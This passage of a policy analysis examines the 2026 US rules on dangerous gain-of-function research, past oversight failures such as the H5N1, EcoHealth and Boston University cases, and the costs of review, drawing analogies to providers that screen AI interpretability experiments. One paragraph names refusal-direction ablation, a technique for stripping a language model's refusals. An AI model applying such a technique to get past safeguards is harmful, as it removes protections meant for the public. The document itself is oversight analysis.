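- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
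- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy gives examples, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or trade losses in an important farm commodity, but sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

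The seven outcomes are close to the seven effects of the 2012 policy, but the list of agents is gone. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. A "biological agent" now includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials, which covers ordinary bread mould. "Altering" the range of hosts includes narrowing it. On their own, the seven outcomes would cover a great deal of routine microbiology. The condition about society is the main thing that excludes it, but is also the vaguest part of the definition.

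Whether a project is prohibited or needs review depends on how likely the outcome is. If the researchers aim for the outcome, or run a substantial risk of it, federal agencies cannot fund the project. If the outcome is only a possibility, the project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after an independent review. Projects belong in this second category only if experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Because neither threshold is defined as a percentage, two committees could agree that an experiment has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a more transmissible virus and still put it in different categories.

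Official summaries make this harder. *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, includes activities that merely "have the potential" to produce one of the outcomes among dangerous gain-of-function activities. The policy itself leaves such cases open to review. A researcher who read only the web page might drop a project that could have gone ahead.

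The policy is also somewhat inconsistent about benefits. Its opening rules out the riskiest research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says that some of this research will help develop vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. Reviewers could use the footnote to decide that a valuable project falls outside the definition, or they could treat it as an acknowledgement that doesn't affect their decision.

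### Purely computational research

The policy does not prohibit research done only on a computer, even if it is meant to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on the computer's results, and the agent would meet one of the definitions. The lead researcher on a computational project probably still has to sign a statement about the project, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics.

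For computational work, the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. This provision, covered in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), creates no duty for anyone who builds or runs a model.

A biological design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, so the government can intervene only at the laboratory stage. Refusal-direction ablation has no laboratory stage, and the altered model can give harmful answers as soon as the experiment runs, although somebody still has to act on them.

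### One project from proposal to result

Suppose Dr Ortiz, a virologist at a state university with NIH grants, wants to know which mutations let a bird flu virus resist a common antiviral drug, so that doctors can recognise resistant infections early. Her first plan is to produce resistant viruses in the laboratory and study them.

Before she applies for funding, she has to compare her plan with the definitions. Drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and she is trying to produce it. If the resistant virus could cause serious harm to society, the plan is prohibited and no review can approve it. She changes the plan so that her team will measure how well the drug works against virus samples from patients. The team no longer aims to produce resistance, but the virus might become more resistant while they grow the samples, and her colleagues do not think this is highly unlikely. The new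 plan is therefore potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

Ortiz has to put this conclusion in a signed statement, called an attestation. Hers is positive, meaning that the project may fall under the rules, so she needs an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she can submit the proposal. She writes the analysis with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the work. Members may not have a conflict of interest, and the policy encourages universities to include local residents. The committee is less independent than a court or an auditor, because it helps write the analysis and also judges the project.

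A university official then certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that Ortiz has classified her project correctly. NIH checks the attestation when it receives the proposal, and would have to flag the project if she had missed the problem.

If NIH is considering the proposal for funding, Ortiz and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Ortiz might switch to a weakened strain for the longer experiments and set a level of resistance at which the team destroys a sample. The plan must also cover computer security, physical access to the laboratory and what she will disclose to journals. Under the policy, this is not a plan for carrying out even "potential" dangerous research, which is confusing because agencies may fund such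 research after review. The sensible reading is that the changes should make the dangerous outcome much less likely.

NIH sends the documents to the independent third-party review body. A single body will serve the whole government, with experts in fields from microbiology and medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can contribute information.

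The body should send NIH its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". If Ortiz and her committee need six weeks to write the assessment and the plan, and the body takes the full 90 days, the special review adds 132 days to the ordinary wait for a grant. During a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or if the work is critical to national security, the head of an agency may ask the body to complete its review within 30 days. NIH makes the final decision, but the policy does not settle whether NIH could fund a project against the body's advice.

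Ortiz gets her grant on condition that she follows the plan, and her university's committee checks at least once a year that she does. In the second year, one of her virus samples turns out to spread between cells much more easily than before. Her work may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so she must stop at once and notify the university's official, the committee and NIH within 24 hours. If the risk had grown without reaching that point, she would still have had to stop and report, but without the 24-hour limit.

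### Negative attestations, audits and penalties

Most researchers will sign a negative attestation, which declares that their project falls outside the rules, and the review body will never see those projects. The procedure therefore depends heavily on researchers classifying their own work correctly. The university and the funding agency both check the attestation, but they rely mostly on the same proposal, so a careless or dishonest description could mislead both.

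The review body may also audit a random selection of negative attestations, up to 25 per cent a year. There is no minimum, so a body with too few staff could audit 1 per cent, or none, and still comply. Suppose researchers sign 20,000 negative attestations a year and 20 of them are wrong. An audit of a quarter would be expected to include five of the 20. If the auditors recognise half of those, they will find two or three. At two hours for each file, auditing 5,000 files would take 10,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about six people. If the auditors read only the proposals, they would still miss any work that a researcher had left out.

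The penalties will deter many researchers more than the audit will. A researcher who deliberately makes a false attestation can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The same maximum penalty applies to a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly, even if the failure is an honest mistake. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to be cautious.

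New grants and contracts must also include a clause stating that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly obtains federal money through false statements can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Unlike a random audit, the Act could therefore give a laboratory technician who knows what happens in the experiments a financial reason to report a false attestation.

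ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, describes the system as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective policies. There is now a single standard, but its definitions still call for a good deal of judgement. Because the penalties for a wrong judgement are severe, researchers and universities have good reason to want detailed guidance.

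### Whether agencies have issued guidance

The policy sets deadlines of 120 days for some documents and 180 days for others, which is why sources differ on how long agencies have to issue this guidance. All the deadlines run from 20 July 2026, when the policy was issued, not from its public release eight days later.

| Task | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
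| Agencies send research institutions guidance on oversight; officials list the entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Each agency issues guidance for its own mission, including changes to its review and funding procedures | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |
| Institutions set up their committees and appoint a responsible official; agencies add the new terms to grants | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

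NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions only the 120-day deadline. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre (CIDRAP), likewise expected implementation in mid-November. This deadline matters most to a university that needs to know what its committee must do. Even if an agency met it on the last day, the university would have only 60 days left to set up the committee, train its researchers and write its own procedures.

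The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November 2026, and by early December NIH seems not to have issued its guidance. Harvard Medical School still had the policy on the watchlist in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes for researchers, and advised institutions to keep looking out for guidance. The latest entry on the list dates from 16 November, so the list is good evidence that NIH did not issue the guidance early but weaker evidence that it missed the deadline. The list does include NIH guidance of 13 November on a separate policy, about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which suggests that its compilers would have noticed an earlier notice on gain-of-function research. Agencies had until January to issue guidance on their own procedures.

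The delay has practical consequences because work that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous since 2025 stays suspended until the guidance is out and the review body exists. NIH can't sort those projects into prohibited and permissible ones until then. Dr Ortiz's path through the procedure therefore remains hypothetical, since nobody yet knows how strictly the body will interpret "substantial risk" or how often it will meet its 90-day target.

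### Privately funded research and the Canadian approach

In the United States, most of the rules are conditions of federal funding. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Outside it, privately funded research is generally free of federal oversight.

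Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field against the definitions, including projects that a company or a foundation pays for. Once a year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects among them. The policy urges the institution to stop the dangerous ones but does not require it to. The policy only encourages companies with no federal money to set up similar checks, but it warns that not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping dangerous research nationwide would take new legislation.

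Canada has a law of this wider kind, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which Parliament passed in 2009 and which came fully into force in 2015. It generally requires anyone who works with human pathogens above the lowest risk group to have a licence. This applies to drug companies as well as universities, whoever funds the work. To get a licence for research, an organisation must give the Public Health Agency of Canada a risk management plan that explains how it will identify research with dual-use potential. Inspectors can visit, and working without a licence is an offence.

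Canada's rules apply when a laboratory possesses a pathogen, whereas the American policy applies based on what an experiment might produce. The Canadian test is much easier to apply, and a private laboratory can't avoid it by refusing public money. It also covers a great deal of harmless work, since the licensed risk groups include common bacteria such as salmonella. But most individual experiments need no separate government approval, and the licence holder has to identify the worrying ones itself.

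Like the Canadian agency and unlike NIH, an internals provider can apply its conditions to every user regardless of who pays for the research, because it controls access to its own machines. It could license a laboratory once and let it flag its own risky experiments, as the Canadian agency does, or ask for a description of each experiment, as the American agencies do. Canada's law also covers a person who keeps a dangerous pathogen in secret, although inspectors have to find that person first. A provider has no authority over private copies of open-weight models.

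## What dual-use review missed

The American rules changed so often partly because risky experiments kept getting past them. Between 2001 and 2022, several became public only after the work was done. In some cases no rule required a review, and in others a reviewer decided the rule did not apply. Officials and researchers still dispute whether some of these cases were failures.

### Mousepox and bird flu

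In 2001 a team in Canberra led by Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that it had accidentally created a deadlier form of mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. The team was trying to turn the virus into a contraceptive vaccine to control the plagues of mice that destroy crops in Australia. The altered virus instead killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and some that the team had vaccinated against it. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the fear that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in the same way. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, cites an article that repeated this fear two decades later.

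No rule required anyone to ask whether the results could help someone make a weapon, because the rules on genetic modification dealt with laboratory safety. Asking might not have helped, since the team didn't expect a deadlier virus. But two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that earlier research had made the outcome predictable. If they were right, a reviewer who knew that research could have seen what the team missed. The Fink committee's 2004 list began with experiments that make a vaccine ineffective.

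By contrast, the researchers behind the 2011 bird flu studies got the result they were looking for. H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, and both found that it could in ferrets. NIH had paid for the work after judging its scientific merit. No federal policy yet required a dual-use review before funding.

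The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first considered the studies after the teams had written them up for *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority now thought that the papers would give less direct help to someone planning misuse than it had feared, and that health officials could use the data to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The government also had no practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this outcome.

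The reversal doesn't prove that the board's first advice was wrong. When the board was asked, the viruses already existed and reviewers at two journals had read the manuscripts, so it could only choose between full publication and a form of secrecy that nobody knew how to run. It is also debatable whether an earlier review should have stopped the work. In the literature that GAO examined, some authors credit the studies with identifying the kinds of mutation that would let H5N1 spread among people, while others object that the studies did not lead directly to any vaccine or drug. The 2012 federal policy moved the first check earlier, to the agencies that fund the research.

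### Four projects in seven years

Only four projects ever reached the panel that the 2017 framework created at the federal health department (HHS), according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Sent to the panel | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9, another bird flu | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Funded without the risky part |
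| 2024 | Not public | Not funded |

Both projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013, before the government paused funding for such work, so the panel saw only two new proposals in about seven years.

Accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the panel found it acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH then funded a version with safer methods. According to ASPR, the panel found the risky part unacceptable as proposed. HHS does not publish proposals it hasn't funded, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

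The framework was meant to be narrow and excluded natural viruses, disease surveillance and vaccine production, so a small number of referrals does not by itself show that it failed. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria for referral were clear and adequate. Two other figures suggest that more projects at least came close to qualifying for referral. NIH identified 21 projects with experiments subject to the 2014 funding pause, and from late 2017 to mid-2024 it supported 200 to 300 projects a year that involved the pathogens and toxins on the older dual-use list. Neither group matches the framework's definition, so nobody can use these figures to calculate what share of the relevant projects the panel missed.

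GAO's main criticism in 2023 concerned how research was referred to the panel. The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and agencies had to send research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. HHS had never explained how likely that outcome had to be. One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean more likely than not and others to mean certain. An experiment with a 70 per cent chance of producing such a pathogen would go to the panel on the first reading but not the second.

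Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that more clarity would help. NIH disagreed, but its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which made all the referrals, had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion". By December 2025 HHS had still not defined the phrase in the earlier policy. The 2026 policy replaced that phrase with thresholds that are just as open to interpretation.

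For every project it saw, the panel either asked for changes or rejected part of it. If review failed, it was mostly because projects never reached the panel.

### The coronavirus grant to EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, received an NIH grant in 2014 to study how bat coronaviruses might come to infect people. It passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The fullest account of the grant's oversight is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), which audited this grant and two later ones, worth about $8 million in total.

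In May 2016, NIAID staff read in a progress report that the researchers had made hybrid coronaviruses. They asked EcoHealth whether the work fell under the pause on gain-of-function funding. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous and promised that the researchers would stop and tell NIAID immediately if a hybrid's growth exceeded a set benchmark. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and wrote the promise into the grant as a condition. In 2018 it reviewed the work under the new framework, again decided that the rules did not cover it, and kept the condition.

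From then on, NIH depended on EcoHealth to report any unexpected result. EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it on 3 August, more than two years after the research it covered had ended. NIH concluded from the report that one virus had grown enough that EcoHealth had been required to report it immediately.

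EcoHealth disputes both points, saying that it filed the report on time and that the experiment did not show enhanced growth. The auditors, who did not judge the science, found that someone had opened a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019, but they had no evidence that EcoHealth had submitted it then.

They also did not judge NIH's decision to keep the work away from the panel. According to GAO, NIH explained that nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and that the experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to people. This is a reasonable reading of the framework, but it is hard to reconcile with the special condition, because NIAID thought enhanced growth likely enough to plan for but not to ask the panel about. NIAID handled a second EcoHealth grant similarly in 2020. Staff noticed a possible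 pandemic pathogen, asked EcoHealth about it, and decided within a week that even NIAID's own review committee did not need to see the proposal.

The audit therefore shows that the monitoring failed, but it doesn't show that NIH broke the rules on referral. Nor does it concern the origin of COVID-19. In its 2026 review, GAO found no source that had definitively traced any outbreak to this kind of research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that such research had caused the pandemic.

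After the outbreak, the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth couldn't obtain the scientific records NIH wanted. In 2023, HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. The auditors had also found that NIAID never defined "immediate" notification. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists one of their 15 recommendations as still open, which asks NIH to define the term. The 24-hour limit in the 2026 policy helps only if the researcher recognises the result and reports it.

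### Boston University's hybrid virus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper on why the Omicron variant causes milder illness than the original COVID-19 virus. They had made a version of the original virus that carried Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. It killed 80 per cent of the mice they infected, and the *Daily Mail* reported that the university had created a deadly new strain.

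Whether the virus had gained a function depends on the comparison. The original virus killed all the mice of this very susceptible kind, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*, so the hybrid was less deadly than the original. But Omicron, which supplied the hybrid's spike, killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022), so the hybrid was much deadlier than Omicron. The 2017 framework did not settle which comparison counts.

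The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the experiment, but nobody told NIAID. In a statement published in The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university said it had no duty to, because it had paid for the experiment itself, with NIAID money supporting only some of the tools, and because there had been no gain of function.

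Emily Erbelding, a division director at NIAID, said her agency would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance and could have sent them to the HHS panel, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*, which also notes that the policy applied only to federally funded work. NIH had full access to its own records, but to find out whether the policy covered the experiment, it had to write to the university and ask why the paper had acknowledged five NIH grants. The university answered that two had paid for shared equipment and that the authors had cited the other three by mistake, according to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*.

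The framework was also weak because it dealt with proposals before funding, and officials did not generally apply it to experiments that researchers thought of later. The Federal Select Agent Program's list did not cover Boston's hybrid, which combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. CDC had left that virus off the list because every hospital and laboratory that detected it would have had to file reports, and the law allows exemptions for only 60 days. The hybrids that CDC did list in 2021 combined the COVID-19 virus with the SARS virus of 2003.

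A month earlier, the government's own scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a similar study of mice infected with coronaviruses that carried an Omicron spike. The FDA said the framework did not apply because its scientists wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed. He thinks research that could be expected to enhance such a pathogen needs review whatever its purpose.

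Syra Madad, a member of the federal advisory board, thought that the Boston experiment met the criteria for review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider it especially risky, since the virus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the strains in the study. Zimmer and Mueller also report that some scientists thought a review would probably have approved the experiment. If they are right, the missed review changed nothing in the laboratory and mainly harmed public trust. Achenbach (2023) reported in *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* that the finished study, published in *Nature* in January 2023, identified a mutation that might help explain why Omicron is milder.

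Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report such an experiment only if it considered the work potentially dangerous, which it might not do if it still believed that nothing had gained a function. Its yearly report could also arrive after the experiment was over.

### Horsepox and private money

The horsepox project had no federal grants, whereas Boston University had at least some. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, led a team that recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct in nature. An American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans described the result to a World Health Organization (WHO) committee in 2016, and the paper appeared in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Critics objected that it made recreating smallpox look easier.

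The American dual-use policies did not apply to a privately funded Canadian laboratory. They might not have covered the project even at an American university with federal grants, because the 2012 and 2014 policies listed smallpox but not horsepox. Canada's licensing law applied regardless of funding, but it relied on the laboratory to flag its own work.

Evans had told the authorities about the project, but the WHO committee's report suggested that they may not have appreciated its significance. He argued that scientists had already shown with other viruses that such a project was possible, so governments should prepare for it instead of hoping that nobody would try. The journal's dual-use committee judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. As with bird flu, nobody formally weighed the danger of misuse until the manuscript was finished.

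The 2026 policy would cover horsepox work in a federally funded American project, but not at a company that takes no federal money. Nobody knows how much research this leaves out. White House officials couldn't tell GAO, for its 2023 review, how much of the riskiest research had private funding. In 2009, GAO had recommended that a single body regularly assess all high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed, and no such body existed by the end of 2025.

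### Five causes of failure

Most of the cases had more than one cause. The table separates the main ones from those that contributed.

| Cause | Main cases | Also contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| People with an interest in the work reported on it themselves | EcoHealth | Boston, horsepox |
| The rule did not define clearly what triggers a review | The 2017 panel, Boston | EcoHealth |
| Funders decided whether their own projects needed review | The 2017 panel, EcoHealth | Bird flu |
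| The rule covered only publicly funded work | Horsepox | Boston |
| Nobody predicted the result | Mousepox | EcoHealth, if NIH's reading of the growth data is right |

Self-reporting sometimes works. CDC listed the SARS hybrids in 2021 because an official at a research institution had voluntarily told it about a planned experiment. But even an honest institution needs someone with the time and knowledge to recognise a problem. Gillum and Vogel describe biosafety offices with low pay and high turnover. Universities must fund these offices themselves because research grants don't cover the staff, who often have no colleague elsewhere to ask how a federal rule applies.

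There is weaker evidence for blaming funders than for blaming vague rules. GAO compared the 2017 framework with five requirements for good oversight, including independence. It found shortcomings in transparency and in the ability to perform reviews, but did not fault the funders' independence, since NIAID had a separate committee to decide on referrals. The 2020 EcoHealth grant shows the limit of that arrangement, because the staff who handled the grant never sent it to the committee.

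The random audits in the 2026 policy could reduce this dependence somewhat. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the new review body to protect that body's independence.

Secrecy makes all five problems harder to correct. HHS did not publish who sat on the 2017 panel or how it applied its criteria. Officials withheld this information because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. But universities couldn't see how the panel had decided earlier cases, so they had little to guide their own decisions. GAO suggested that HHS publish the members' qualifications and explain its reasoning without revealing names or confidential proposals.

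These cases can't show how often review fails. They became known because someone published a paper, a newspaper picked it up or an auditor asked for a file. Inglesby pointed out in 2022 that nobody had the job of searching the scientific literature for experiments that should have been reviewed. Cases in which a researcher changed a dangerous plan after talking to a biosafety officer are even harder to find.

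An internals provider that wants to screen experiments would have to answer five questions:

- If researchers describe their own experiments, who will check those descriptions against what they actually run?
- Is the rule on disabling safeguards clear enough that two reviewers would make the same decision about the same experiment?
- Who will decide when the provider itself wants the project to go ahead, because it brings in money, users or prestige?
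- Will the rule cover every user of the provider's machines, including paying customers, partners and its own staff?
- What must a researcher do, and how quickly, when an experiment that looked harmless turns out to disable a safeguard?

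## What dual-use review cost, and how far the comparison carries

Dual-use review also delays or discourages research that would have harmed nobody. American biologists have complained about this since 2001, but few people have tried to measure the effect. The most detailed figures come from a study of anthrax and Ebola research, which found a large rise in costs but could not show how much of that rise the rules caused.

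### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. That October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and some others from possessing the pathogens and toxins on the federal select agent list. It also set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly holding a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories holding listed agents to register and to submit for background checks the names of staff who needed access. These laws control who may work with a pathogen much more than which experiments they may do, so they resemble tiered access more than screening.

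In 2010, Dias, Casman and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* comparing research on two of the listed pathogens before and after 2002. They counted papers, authors and institutions, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how many times as much a paper cost after 2002 as before.

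| Subject | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.67 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.33 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.53 times |

The cost per paper rose in all three fields, so the laws cannot be the whole explanation. If the trend in *Klebsiella* research also affected the other two fields, it accounts for a 1.53-fold increase in each. That leaves an unexplained 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

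The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* presented the study as evidence against the two laws. Morse, who worked at CDC and had helped design the first select agent rules in the 1990s, was more doubtful. He was not neutral, but his objections are sound. Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of high-containment animal studies. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for these pathogens had risen steeply, and money spent on new staff and equipment can take years to produce papers.

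By most other measures, the two fields were growing. Researchers published many more papers a year, the work spread to more institutions, and newcomers arrived, though many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. That is odd, because the rules had the least bearing on that research. In interviews, scientists told the team that their partnerships had survived but that sending samples had become slow and tedious. Nearly all complained about paperwork.

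Surveys from the same period found similar complaints. Morse cites one by Sandia National Laboratories from 2004 and 2005, in which more than 20 per cent of select agent researchers reported effects on their collaborations and about 40 per cent said they had paid for security upgrades with research money. But in a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Most of these scientists apparently accepted regulation but objected to how the rules worked.

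The government's cost forecast was too broad to be very useful. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first full year. For 1,500 institutions, the total could have been from $35 million to $1.1 billion. By the end of 2012, only a little over 400 facilities had registered. Some of the others may have given up their pathogens to avoid the rules, but the forecast may also have been too high. In addition, hospital laboratories do not have to register if they destroy or pass on their samples within a week of diagnosis.

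### The funding halts of 2014 and 2025

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said it had halted 21 projects. NIH had exempted ten of them during the pause, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 may have waited more than three years.

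Officials exempted 10 of the 21 projects, which suggests that the pause initially stopped much work that they did not, on reflection, want to stop. It also let through work that some of them worried about. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal committee of NIH scientists who discussed stricter scrutiny of the Wuhan experiments in 2016 and then allowed them to go ahead. The group campaigns against this kind of research, but federal auditors also found that officials had doubts about the same grant and settled them without a full review.

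The halt in 2025 affected more projects. In June, NIH (2025) gave its grant holders 12 days to search their own work for dangerous gain-of-function research and ruled out exceptions. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, according to reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, more than the newspapers had reported. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

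Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis projects under the part of the executive order about making a pathogen resistant to drugs or harder to detect. Most of the suspended studies were about how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. To study this, scientists commonly alter genes one at a time and see what changes, and a few of the altered bacteria may be more resistant. The American Society for Microbiology told NIH, in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, that some of the halted experiments had been standard practice, done safely, for more than 40 years (ASM 2025).

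Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had tried to exclude many of these projects. They listed everything that might fall under the order, then removed the projects they judged did not, but Memoli made them submit the full list. Treatment Action Group describes this as overruling experts who had found nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies safe. NIH said in a statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" when the order called for a temporary pause of everything that might qualify. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether a pause should cover every possible case until someone has examined it. A pause that broad is safer, but it disrupts research much more if the examination takes a long time.

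NIH still had the flagged research on hold in July 2026 and, it seems, in early December. If 40 projects were idle from mid-July 2025 to early December 2026, they lost about 55 project-years. NIH may have released some projects earlier, and scientists whose grants it suspended could do other work, so 55 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, though it leaves out projects that NIH added to the list later.

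### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued for stricter control of this research for years, so his opinions on successive policies help show what changed. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus, telling Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance. In May 2025, according to Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, he said he would have been "95% supportive" of the executive order had it come from the Bush or Biden administration, but he worried about how an administration that was cutting health agencies would carry it out. By July 2026 he was unsure what the policy meant. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that its possible implementations ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

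Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research. The treatment of the tuberculosis grants fits her view, but it could also mean that officials read a vague order hastily and too cautiously. The motive matters less to researchers than how officials apply the order.

ASM (2026) supported oversight in principle but complained about broad definitions, an ambiguous line between prohibited and reviewable research, and high penalties. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee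 would fill. The Boston University and EcoHealth cases are part of the answer, because in both the people doing or funding the work decided it needed no special review.

Officials who defend the policy emphasise certainty and enforcement. Bhattacharya (2026), writing as director of NIH in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and promised strong and transparent oversight. He also asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it met the definition. CIDRAP notes that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. This answers the charge that the policy would stop vaccine work outright, but not the complaint about vagueness, since a tuberculosis researcher studying drug resistance is several years away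 from any medical product.

### Why nobody knows how much research was lost

A chilling effect is the loss of lawful, useful work that people abandon or never propose because of a rule or the fear of it. The 2025 suspensions are easy to count because the grants already existed, but nobody records when a student reads about them and chooses a different subject.

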